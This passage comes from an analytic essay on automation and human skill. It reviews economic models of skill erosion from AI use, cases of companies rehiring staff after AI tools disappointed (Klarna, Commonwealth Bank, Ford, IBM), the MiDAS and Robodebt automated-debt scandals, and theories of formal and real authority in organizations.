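where p is the probability that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast people learn. With the values from one of the paper's examples (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), she has to take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time. At a failure rate of 10% this rises to 86%, and at 1% to 98%. A firm with very reliable software would have to give up almost all the benefit of automation to keep her skill intact through ordinary work.

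In the same example, the formulas imply that the firm would probably stop involving people well before the expected failure rate fell to 10%. But a failure in this model costs the firm only some lost output and never leads to a lawsuit or a crash. If each failure cost ten times as much, the 10% figure would become 1%. Whether to keep a human fallback therefore depends on the cost of failure as well as the software's reliability, so a hospital has more reason than a call centre to keep people who can work without the software.

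Singh and colleagues then let workers choose between two identical firms. Both pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete by offering jobs in which people learn. This gives a firm a reason to involve workers even if it will never need them as a fallback. The firm now focuses on its more skilled employees, because involving them reduces output less and further skill is worth more to them on the job market. In this version, a more capable AI also leads firms to involve workers more, because people learn more from it.

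When workers can change employers, total investment in training may be higher or lower than if they could not leave. If workers care little about how much a job teaches them, a firm invests less, because a competitor can hire the people it has trained. The economist Gary Becker described this problem in 1962. If workers care a great deal, a firm may invest more. Or one firm may train workers while the other hires from it.

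Even when workers can change jobs, more reliable AI can reduce the human role. In the paper's example, firms involve people most when the AI fails about half the time, and less as it becomes more reliable. The model also holds fixed how much the market pays for skill. An adjuster will prefer a job that keeps her good at unusual claims only if another insurer will later pay for that ability. If most insurers have stopped hiring such people, threatening to leave gives her little bargaining power.

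### Early gains and lasting dependence

A firm may accept a permanent loss of skill even if it foresees it. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a decision-maker who chooses how heavily a worker should use AI. Part of the tool's productivity gain is the same for every worker, and part depends on the worker's expertise, which heavy use gradually erodes. They find that a decision-maker who fully anticipates this erosion may still adopt the tool, even though the worker eventually becomes less productive than before adoption.

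A firm can rationally adopt a tool that eventually lowers its workers' output, because the gains come first. In an invented example, a tool adds $20,000 a year to a worker's output for three years, then permanently leaves it $5,000 a year lower than it would have been without the tool. If the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, the gains are worth about $49,700 today and the losses about $37,600, so it adopts the tool. At 5%, the gains are worth about $54,500 and the losses about $86,400, so it declines. Once the worker has lost the skill, going back would mean several years of poor output while they relearn the job, and the firm may not want to pay for those years either.

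Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which the worker ends up worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI. This can happen if managers think only about the short term, or if they ignore the value of the worker's skill to people outside the firm. Caosun and Aral also find that when the tool's benefit depends less on expertise, workers' skills can diverge permanently, with experienced workers reaching their full potential and less experienced ones losing their skill altogether. Small differences in managers' incentives can decide which outcome a worker gets.

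*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends this model to a firm with junior and senior staff. AI gradually takes over work that people can write down, and juniors can become seniors only by practising on what remains. In the main simulation, the firm saves money immediately and loses no output until 2032, when it no longer has enough senior staff. The loss is only 1.5% of its work in 2035 and reaches 9% by 2050. But its capacity to do the work that AI does not cover shrinks much sooner and much further, by 41% to 79% over the years from 2035 to 2050.

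These dates depend heavily on how fast AI absorbs experienced people's knowledge, and Catrinescu acknowledges that nobody has measured this. In the simulation, though, a manager who watched output would see nothing wrong for years. The hard cases are in the work that AI does not cover. The simulated firm can avoid the problem by deliberately giving juniors such work and making them answerable for it, but it has to start while its accounts still look excellent.

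Dependence on AI can also outlast the advantage that caused it. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) simulates workers who tend to copy peers who do better. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, and work done with AI is worth b. Workers gradually become experts by working alone and gradually lose their skill by using AI. Experts start using AI only if b is greater than 1.

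If b later drops to 0.6, everyone would eventually do better without AI, but no one is still an expert. A person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and earns little, so few others copy her, and she may go back to AI before her skill recovers. In the main version of the model, people return to unaided work only if b drops below about 0.32. If they relearn twice as fast, this threshold rises to 0.49. The speed of forgetting doesn't change the threshold, but it does affect how quickly people become trapped.

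Lambiotte also simulates a period of low prices, during which the value of AI rises from 0.6 to 1.2 before returning to 0.6. When the rise lasted 15 time units, all twenty simulated populations went back to working mostly without AI, but when it lasted 17, none did. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, the threshold is around four months.

The outcome also depends on who holds the skill. Some simulated populations began with the same share of AI users and the same average skill but ended in opposite states. Skill held by people who still worked without AI influenced the outcome about three times as much as the same amount held by AI users. If firms are at all similar to these populations, a small team that regularly works without the software could be worth more than the same amount of fading skill spread across the whole staff.

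However, Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, and the people in it copy one another without planning ahead. A firm can foresee that recovery will take two years and pay for it, as the Finnish accounting firm did after losing its program. But a firm can also plan carefully and decide that recovery is not worth the money, as in Caosun and Aral's result.

### When keeping people is profitable

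One reason for optimism is that very large organizations may keep experts simply because they always have work for them. At the insurer with 100,000 claims a year, the long-run share of hard cases gives twelve adjusters far too little to do. An insurer with a million claims and the same share would have about 8,300 hard cases a year, enough to keep more than sixteen adjusters fully occupied. It would not have to invent practice for them, so most of the $1.55 million cost would disappear. A mistake in its software would also affect ten times as many customers.

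Practice can also help in ordinary years because it serves as an audit of the software. People who know the work may also get a failed system running again sooner, which Gan and Gan's simulation leaves out. An organization need not give up much automation if exercises prepare people as well as routine cases do. In the simulation, the first few units of training cost less than practice on real work, so even the organization with the best checker keeps a little training after it has dropped all practice.

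In some lines of work, customers may pay for the fallback. Gan and Gan cite a model by Andreas Bauer (2026) in which preserved human skill, together with liability for mistakes, can signal competence in markets for expert services. Customers in these markets often cannot judge the quality of what they bought, even afterwards. Someone whose accountant says the books are in order, for example, usually has to take her word for it. A promise to pay for any mistake costs less for a firm that makes few of them, so a competent firm can afford a promise that an incompetent one may not. Keeping people who can catch the software's errors lowers that cost further.

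This gives a firm a reason to keep skilled people even when failures are rare, because their skill helps it win customers every year. But it only works if customers can tell whether the skill is real. The Finnish accountants produced correct reports for seven years without being able to do the work themselves, and a firm could similarly advertise experts who had not handled a difficult case in seven years.

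A test could make the claim credible. Gan and Gan suggest measuring how many planted errors staff detect without the software. With 100 faulty cases and 100 correct ones, such a test can distinguish a team that detects half of the errors from one that detects 90%. It cannot reliably detect a decline over a single period, so a firm would have to use many more cases or repeat the test over several years.

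Some people may also keep working without AI because its output becomes less valuable as more people use it. When Lambiotte adds a strong enough version of this effect to the model, the population no longer gets trapped, and AI users and non-users coexist. The effect is plausible in design or journalism, where customers pay for distinctive work, but less so in insurance, where customers expect similar claims to get similar treatment.

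### Substitutes for a human fallback

Even an organization that takes failures seriously may find that buying a second system protects it more cheaply than keeping its own experts. By Gan and Gan's formula, the organization that detects only 21.5% of errors when its best checker fails would detect about 84% if it also had an independent backup as good as the intermediate checker. No feasible amount of refresher training would raise detection that much so quickly.

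However, the backup has to fail on different cases from the main system. If both systems learned from the same old flood claims, both may reject the sunken car, and the second then adds only false confidence. A person can also make the same mistake as the software, for example if an adjuster and a model both consult the same incorrect reference guide. It is hardest to show that the two fail independently in new situations, because there are no past cases on which to compare them.

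An organization can also become more cautious during a failure. In the simulation, the organization with the best checker detects 21.5% of errors at the start of an interruption if it accepts false alarms on 5% of correct cases. If it accepts them on 20%, it detects 50.6% of errors with no additional skill. An insurer could do this by holding back every claim that looks slightly odd. This would give it more time, though someone would still have to examine those claims eventually.

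The most cautious response is to delay all decisions or suspend the service. An organization that can do this without the kind of harm robotaxis caused when they stopped in San Francisco needs much less skill of its own, and sometimes none.

Waiting for help works best if someone is available to give it. Twenty insurers that each face a baffling event once in twenty years could share a team of specialists, who would then see about one a year and stay in practice. Each insurer would pay a twentieth of the cost. This works for events that affect one insurer at a time, such as a burst water main in one town. If faulty brakes affect all twenty in the same week, nineteen will have to wait while the team helps the first.

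Outside experts also lack local knowledge, such as why the insurer worded an exclusion as it did in 2019. Someone also has to train them. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that people who now get good results from AI rely on judgment they built before it arrived, and that the conditions that produced such people are eroding. A consultancy can hire experts other firms trained, but if every firm depends on consultants, the consultancies will have to train their own. They might do this well, since they would see more unusual cases than anybody else.

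An organization can adopt these substitutes without being reckless, which matters for the argument about hard cases. An insurer that has a second system, pauses doubtful claims and has a contract with a consultancy may be well protected without employing any adjuster who could handle the sunken car.

### Keeping or letting go

The insurer's original calculation can now include most of these considerations. Suppose an event like the faulty brakes would cost $20 million without a practised team, the team would prevent the whole loss, and keeping it in practice costs $1.55 million a year. These amounts are invented, but they illustrate how easily the decision changes.

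| Circumstances | Expected benefit per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Event every ten years, insurer bears the whole loss | $2.0 million | Keep |
| The same, but customers bear 70% of the loss | $0.6 million | Let go |
| Customers bear 70%, but practice also saves $1.2 million a year by finding software errors | $1.8 million | Keep |
| Insurer bears the whole loss, but the event comes every fifty years | $0.4 million | Let go |
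| Event every ten years, insurer bears the whole loss, but consultants could prevent it for $5 million | $0.5 million | Let go |

An organization is most likely to keep people as a fallback if they also earn money in ordinary years, because that income does not depend on a disaster. Otherwise, keeping them makes financial sense only if failures are fairly frequent, the organization must pay for most of the damage, and no cheaper protection is available. Better software makes frequent failures less likely every year. Regulators and courts have the most influence over how much of the damage the organization must pay for.

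The insurer also has to guess how often such events happen, and it has almost no evidence about a kind of event that has never happened. If the true rate is one in ten years, there is about a 35% chance that ten years will pass without one. A manager who has seen none in ten years could easily conclude that the rate is closer to one in fifty years and dismiss the team. With a required minimum, the manager doesn't have to make this guess, which Gan and Gan count as one of its advantages, but the regulator must then decide how much skill is enough for an event that nobody has seen.

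## What organizations have done: rehiring, retaining and doing without

In 2025 and 2026, several large companies hired or kept people after being disappointed by AI tools. The Associated Press reports that this happens often enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", although it is hard to know how common it is. The companies tried to do without human skill, found that they needed it and paid to get it back. They seem to give the fourth premise only limited support, because in most of them the change was smaller than the headlines suggest and little of it concerned hard cases.

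### Four companies that changed course

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. The union's members answering the phones disagreed. The union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders taking calls. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

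On 21 August the bank backed down and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The 45 workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout. They still had their jobs, although some later accounts call this rehiring. They made up less than 2% of the 2,400 contact centre staff that Information Age counts at the bank. The bank had misjudged how much work there was, and it did not say that the bot had failed on unusual calls.

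The bank has continued to cut jobs since then. The Business Times' *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* gives the union's figures of about 300 roles in February 2026 and about 120 in April. Automation affected only six of the 120. In May the chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that smaller teams would do some of the work and that "pretending otherwise" would not protect anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. The bank is also spending A$90 million on an AI skills programme for its staff.

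Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI assistant in 2024. OpenAI, whose technology Klarna uses, says the assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats in its first month, the equivalent of 700 full-time agents. Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, that quality had suffered, and that customers would always be able to reach a person.

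According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), the change began as a pilot with two new agents working from home. Klarna hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas this way, and eventually to replace the few thousand agents it used through outside contractors. So Klarna had never stopped using people for customer service, and the new plan mainly changed who those people would be. Siemiatkowski still expected the company's own workforce to fall from about 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson confirmed that Klarna was not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring the freelance agents (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

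Klarna's later figures show the same pattern. CX Dive (2025) reports that by the third quarter of 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations that quarter, 19% more than a year earlier, but it had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. At the end of 2025, Klarna reported that its headcount was 49% lower than in 2022. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reports a profit of $17 million in the first quarter of 2026, after a loss of $90 million a year earlier.

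Klarna seems to send its harder cases to people. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024, it repeated the documentation and quickly passed him on to a human agent. But it's less clear how good those agents are. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers to complicated questions, and that Klarna had laid off staff with institutional knowledge. Klarna says that customers rate the assistant about as highly as they rate its human agents.

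Both accounts could be true, because a company's average rating mostly reflects simple questions. If 5% of questions are hard, and satisfaction with the answers to those falls from 80% to 40%, the overall figure drops by only two points. A freelancer with flexible hours can keep the promise that customers will always reach a person, but whether she can resolve a dispute that the documentation does not cover depends on how much Klarna teaches her and what it lets her decide.

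Ford comes closest to what the fourth premise describes. In June 2026 its executives told reporters the company had relied too heavily on automated quality systems and too little on its most experienced engineers. Charles Poon, the head of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" expected that giving AI its design requirements would produce a good product, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. The Next Web (2026) reports that experienced people had left before anyone transferred their knowledge to the systems, and that Poon was vague about why they had left.

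Over three years Ford brought in about 350 veteran engineers. Ford said it added them "through internal promotions or new talent" (quoted in Rosenholtz, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*), although headlines called this rehiring. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers. On its website, Ford (2026) gives a lower figure of roughly 300 and says the engineers have no daily production duties. They run compulsory weekly design reviews to look for weak points before a part reaches the factory, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools.

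The company is therefore paying people to look for unforeseen problems and to teach their successors, as the argument about hard cases predicts. It can also easily afford them. By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). If each engineer costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure), all 350 cost $87.5 million, and preventing less than 2% of the recall costs would cover that. Unlike the insurer with its faulty brakes, Ford doesn't have to guess how often its quality checks will fail, because by July 2025 it had already issued 90 recalls that year, more than any carmaker had ever issued in a full year.

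The engineers' contribution is harder to measure. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new cars. But it had also merged its engineering, manufacturing and supply departments, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. The biggest improvement was in infotainment. The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, and Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America.

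The engineers' jobs may not be permanent either. Rosenholtz suspects that they are training their own replacements, since part of their job is to improve the AI tools. Ford has more than 1,000 AI cameras inspecting parts in 33 plants. If the veterans build what they know into the tools, Ford will need fewer of them to deal with familiar faults, and its ability to deal with new faults will depend on what the younger engineers have learned.

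IBM is sometimes included among the companies that reversed course, but the evidence is weaker. It introduced AskHR, a chatbot for staff questions about pay and benefits, in 2017, and the next year required more than 20,000 workers to use it instead of asking the human resources department, because nobody was using it, an executive told Fortune (2024). IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise* reports 11.5 million interactions in 2024, of which AskHR passed only 6% to a specialist, though that is still about 690,000. The other 94% "were contained within the platform", but that presumably includes interactions where the employee gave up, so they may not all have been solved.

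Information Age says that IBM rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources department. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said instead that AI had taken over the work of several hundred people in the department and that the savings had paid for more programmers and salespeople (Shibu, 2025, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*). SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, notes that IBM did not say when the cuts happened.

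IBM's hiring plans may matter more for the fourth premise. Thubron reports in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI after automation fails* that IBM said in February 2026 it would triple entry-level hiring, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do. The recruits are to focus on judgment, customers and overseeing AI. This is still only a plan, but if IBM carries it out and gives the recruits enough varied work, it will be training people who could later handle its hard cases.

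### What employers tell pollsters

Surveys cover many more companies, but their questions are about jobs. The most widely quoted survey comes from Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire. Of 2,000 American hiring managers, 32% said their organization had cut a role or let somebody go mainly because of AI or automation, and had later rehired. Published descriptions differ on whether the rehiring had to be for exactly the same role, as in IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, or could be for a similar one, as in Thubron. Of the managers who reported rehiring, 40% cited institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, 38% an unexpected need for oversight or quality control, and 35% disappointing productivity gains.

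Gartner, which sells research and advice to managers, surveyed 321 leaders of customer service departments in October 2025. Only 20% had reduced their number of agents because of AI, according to MH&L's *Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI Will Rehire* (2026). Gartner predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that made such cuts will hire people for similar work under different job titles. (If so, a survey that asks about exactly the same role will miss them.)

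The share of managers who reported cuts followed by rehiring in Robert Half's survey was larger than the share who reported any cuts in Gartner's. Both results can be right, because Gartner asked only about customer service, while a hiring manager answering Robert Half might count a single rehire in any role, even in a company of 10,000 people.

Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed business leaders. Thubron reports that 39% had made people redundant because of AI and that 55% admitted to wrong decisions about those redundancies. If the 55% includes only leaders who had made cuts, about 21% of all those surveyed had regrets. Leaders can regret a redundancy because it was badly handled or cost too much, even if they didn't lose anyone who could deal with unusual cases.

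None of these surveys can show how often organizations keep the ability to work without their software. If 100 companies automated a task, 30 of them might cut staff and 10 of those might later rehire. A survey could record all of this without showing whether 10 or 80 of the companies could still do the task by hand, because that depends on the 70 that cut nobody. The Finnish accounting firm that lost its asset software would have been one of the 70. It had kept Sue and Amy on the payroll, so it would have reported no cuts and no rehiring, even though they had forgotten the work or never learned it.

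A company that stops recruiting beginners may report no AI redundancies. Managers who have not yet faced a serious failure have little reason to regret anything, even if nobody on their staff could handle one. A researcher would have to switch off the software and test staff at many companies, including those whose managers see no problem, to measure the loss directly.

The surveys cast doubt on how carefully firms make these choices. Ivanova reports that IBM, which sells AI services, surveyed 2,000 chief executives and found that 64% invested in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefit, because they feared falling behind. The economic models of the human fallback assume that a firm weighs the cost of practice against the risk of failure, but many firms may lose the skill without ever making that comparison.

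### Two governments that automated accusations

Some organizations have removed human judgment and continued operating that way while errors accumulated. The best-documented examples are two government systems that accused people of taking benefits they weren't entitled to. They show how an institution can behave after it automates a decision badly, but they are poor evidence of how current AI fails, because both followed fixed rules rather than using a language model.

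Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants reported with records from their employers. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days could be found to have committed fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

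The agency used the system in this way until August 2015, about 22 months. It later reviewed its own decisions, with these results:

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these amount to about 44,000 wrong findings. (The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of about half of the fully automated cases.) The agency was wrong less often when people were involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with people involved, nearly half of the decisions were wrong, so some staff were probably approving findings with little review.

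Claimants had complained from early on, but each knew only about their own case, and many could not get through to the agency by telephone. Meanwhile the errors brought in money, and the fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $60 million in little over a year. The agency stopped the automatic findings only after federal officials raised concerns and claimants sued in federal court. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay another $20 million, nine years after the system's launch.

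Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, was much larger. The welfare department had long compared the income people reported with tax records. Its officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for pay records. From 2016, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week and required recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, the software divided the annual income in their tax records evenly across 26 fortnights.

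This goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. For example, a man might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and correctly report no income while he receives benefits. His annual income is $26,000, so the software assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, and he appears to have hidden $13,000 over the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. Irregular income is a familiar exception, and very common among people who need benefits. An officer with the man's payslips would have seen the mistake in minutes.

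In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received the first letters owed nothing. The share of invalid debts was much higher, because the law did not allow the department to base a debt on averaging alone. In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

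The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme had gone ahead despite warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would be unlawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the administrative appeals tribunal, ruled that the department could not establish a debt in this way. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, so the ruling helped only the person who brought the case. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Victims received A$112 million in a first compensation settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

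Australia could have brought the officers back at any time, and the tribunal was already deciding individual cases correctly. Both countries had people who could recognize an exception, but those who ran the systems let them decide too few cases.

### A manufacturer that could work by hand

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, suddenly lost the use of much of its software in March 2019, when criminals encrypted thousands of its computers and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay, disconnected its plants from the network and switched many to manual operation. Workers used printed order lists and pen and paper. In some plants, retired employees came back to help colleagues who had never worked that way.

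The smelters kept running. The division that shapes aluminium into parts suffered most, but within about two weeks most of it was producing at 70% to 80% of its normal rate, though the unit that makes windows and façades had almost stopped. The attack cost the company more than half a billion kroner, and would presumably have cost much more without manual operation.

The attack took away the company's tools but gave no one an unfamiliar decision to make, so it tested only part of what the argument about hard cases requires. Hydro was also somewhat lucky that it could call on people who had run the plants before the software arrived, and they will not be available for ever. Bainbridge raised the same concern about the automated plants of the 1980s.

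### Who bears the harm and who hears about it

These organizations corrected their mistakes at very different speeds. The speed seems to depend on whether the mistake hurts the organization itself, how easily people can see the damage, and how quickly a complaint reaches somebody who has to act on it.

| Organization | Who bore most of the harm | Who could see it | Time to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
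| Norsk Hydro | The company | Everyone, at once | Hours to days |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff and waiting callers | Staff answering the phones | About four weeks |
| Klarna | Customers, and Klarna if they left | Customers with complicated questions | Over a year |
| Ford | Ford and its customers | The public, through recalls | Several years |
| Michigan's agency | People accused of fraud | Each victim separately | 22 months |
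| Australia's welfare department | People charged with debts | The whole country, from early 2017 | Nearly three more years |

The Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision quickly because the workers who could see the problem had a union that could take the bank to a tribunal. Their own jobs were at stake, so they also had a strong reason to persist. A customer who had waited too long on the phone would have been much easier to ignore. If the bank had cut staff by not replacing people who left, there might have been no dispute.

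Ford had a strong financial reason to act but received the evidence late, because a faulty design may not lead to a recall until years after the engineers have finished it. Mistakes at a drive-through window show up within seconds, but even errors that everyone can see do not guarantee a quick response. McDonald's tried an AI ordering system that gave one customer 260 Chicken McNuggets and tried to put bacon on ice cream, and the trial lasted three years before the company ended it.

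Robodebt is the clearest case of that. Newspapers, lawyers and members of parliament were discussing its errors within months, and complaints reached ministers. But the government was collecting money from the errors and had counted on this income in its budget. In terms of the economic models, the government bore a negative share of the harm, at least until the courts made it repay the money. Unlike Klarna's customers, Robodebt's victims could not take their business elsewhere.

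Six organizations are too few to separate these influences, and these six are not typical. They became known because something went wrong publicly, so the comparison leaves out organizations that quietly kept their experts and those that gave up that expertise but have not yet had an emergency. The two slowest to respond to known complaints were also government agencies that could take money from people, a power most companies lack.

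An insurer that wrongly rejects the claim for the sunken car is in a position closer to that of Michigan's unemployment agency than to Ford's. It keeps the money it should have paid. The owner sees only his own rejection, and if another model answers his complaint, the insurer's staff may never learn of the mistake. He can change insurers, though, while the people MiDAS accused could not choose another unemployment agency.

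## Whether deciding exceptions gives people real authority

Suppose the first four premises hold, and the claim for the sunken car reaches a skilled adjuster in time. She reads the flood exclusion, decides that it does not apply to a burst water main, and pays the owner.

She clearly controls what happens to this owner. It is harder to say whether she has any influence over how the insurer treats everyone else, and the gradual disempowerment argument is about people losing this broader influence.

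### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Real authority tends to go to whoever knows more. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows much more and they both want roughly the same thing, the boss does better to accept the subordinate's proposal.

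In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick one blindly. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability

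(1 − E) × e

Suppose a claims manager has time to understand one unusual file in ten, while the adjuster under her understands nine in ten. The manager has the final say on every file, but the adjuster gets her way when she understands a file and the manager doesn't, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of these files. Now the insurer buys software that explains the files to the manager, who then understands eight in ten. The adjuster's share falls to 18%. She also has less reason to investigate, because an hour spent on a file affects the decision only if the manager doesn't already have a view. If she investigates less and understands only half of the files, her share falls to 10%, even though her job description hasn't changed.

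Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, such as having a boss with too much to oversee or facing a decision that cannot wait. Both seem likely in a heavily automated firm, where a few managers are responsible for millions of decisions. This supports the fifth premise, provided the adjuster knows more than the managers do.

When a claims handler reviews the software's decisions, she is like a boss who can overrule a subordinate but may have less information about the case. If her screen shows only a photograph, the words "flood damage, excluded" and a button to confirm, she would be guessing if she overruled the software. Automation bias might lead her to accept the rejection, but careful reasoning would too. The software has no goals of its own, so the real authority lies with whoever set its goals and chose what the screen shows, usually a manager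 or a vendor.

She can recover some of it by finding things out herself, for example by phoning the water company. She cannot do this if her employer allows her only four minutes per file, even if her right to overrule the software is unlimited.

### Tobacco factories where only breakdowns were uncertain

The best evidence for the fifth premise comes from *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of French factories in the 1950s. Crozier called the factories' owner the Industrial Monopoly. *Michel Crozier's Long March*, a history of how he came to write the book, identifies it as the state tobacco company.

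Rules settled almost everything in these factories, and seniority determined who got which job. Crozier explains in *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the book's Portuguese edition, that only the director had the right to make most decisions, but he could not dismiss workers, promote them or choose whom to hire. His staff therefore had little to hope for or fear from him. Crozier compares him to a judge, who keeps the peace between groups without running their affairs.

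The rules could not determine when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. Production workers had to wait for the maintenance workers, and the workshop supervisors did not understand the machines well enough to check the repairs. This gave the maintenance workers considerable power, which Crozier calls hidden and illegitimate. They also protected it. He found that manuals and drawings had disappeared from the factories, and that the maintenance workers taught newcomers by word of mouth.

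Crozier draws a general rule from this in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the book. Where nearly everything is predictable, people who control one of the remaining sources of uncertainty gain power over everyone it affects, and they gain more when few such sources remain. If this also holds for AI, people who handle hard cases need not lose power as those cases become rarer. An adjuster who settles the last 1% of claims could have more power than one who shared half of all claims with fifty colleagues.

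Few of the maintenance workers' colleagues seemed to recognize the power Crozier attributed to them. When his team asked which job mattered most to the running of the factory, 29% of production workers named the director and only 2% named the maintenance workers. None of the supervisors named them. One production worker thought the factory ran on habit and would carry on if everybody left. Perhaps the production workers and supervisors disliked admitting how much they depended on the maintenance workers, or perhaps Crozier overestimated the maintenance workers' power.

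The director also could not replace the maintenance workers, an advantage that most employees lack. An insurer that finds its adjuster too independent can dismiss her or send her files to a contractor. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, Crozier chose French organizations partly because they closely resembled the sociologist Max Weber's ideal of a bureaucracy. Crozier's rule may be weaker where managers have more freedom.

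Crozier cautions that experts keep their strong position only as long as nobody can reduce their work to rules, and that their privileges create pressure to do so. Managers who resent depending on a few people respond with more rules and more central control. An insurer that records an adjuster's reasons and trains the next model on them is doing something similar, whether or not it means to weaken her. More recently, the French researcher Colmellere described factory managers who put the repair of a device at risk by using it to restore their authority in the workshop.

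Authority gained in a new situation may also be brief. In Crozier's account, a crisis makes people depend on individuals who can act without rules, but the organization tolerates this only until it has solved the problem. It then writes new rules, which often leave it more centralized than before.

The maintenance workers also used their power mainly to protect their own group. If two adjusters gain a lot of power over an insurer, they may benefit, but the owner of the sunken car benefits only if they choose to use that power on his behalf. A public worried about losing influence to machines gains very little.

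### Three jobs that deal with exceptions

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, turned Crozier's observation into a theory of why some departments have more say than others. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that the project began when a textbook footnote mentioned Crozier's forthcoming book linking power to uncertainty, and he proposed testing the idea.

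According to the theory, a department's power depends on three conditions. First, it must cope with uncertainty on behalf of others. A repair crew that could not make repairs would have no power over others. Second, it must be central, so that many others depend on its work and would soon suffer if it stopped. It must also be hard to replace.

The team tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, which all had the same easily understood departments. Hickson considered the results clear. Later support was more mixed. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, studied 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. The theory compares departments, so it is only a rough guide to the power of a particular job.

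| Job | Copes with uncertainty | Central | Hard to replace | Likely authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant for driverless cars | Partly | Only as a group | No | Little |
| Claims reviewer | Yes, one file at a time | Rarely | If she has rare expertise | Some, over single claims |
| Senior engineer at a power plant | Yes | Yes | Yes | A good deal |

Waymo's remote assistants only give advice, and if one refuses to answer a car's request, a colleague will. Together, they could cause serious trouble by stopping work during a power cut, but Waymo responded to its San Francisco outage by having its cars send fewer requests, which reduces even that leverage.

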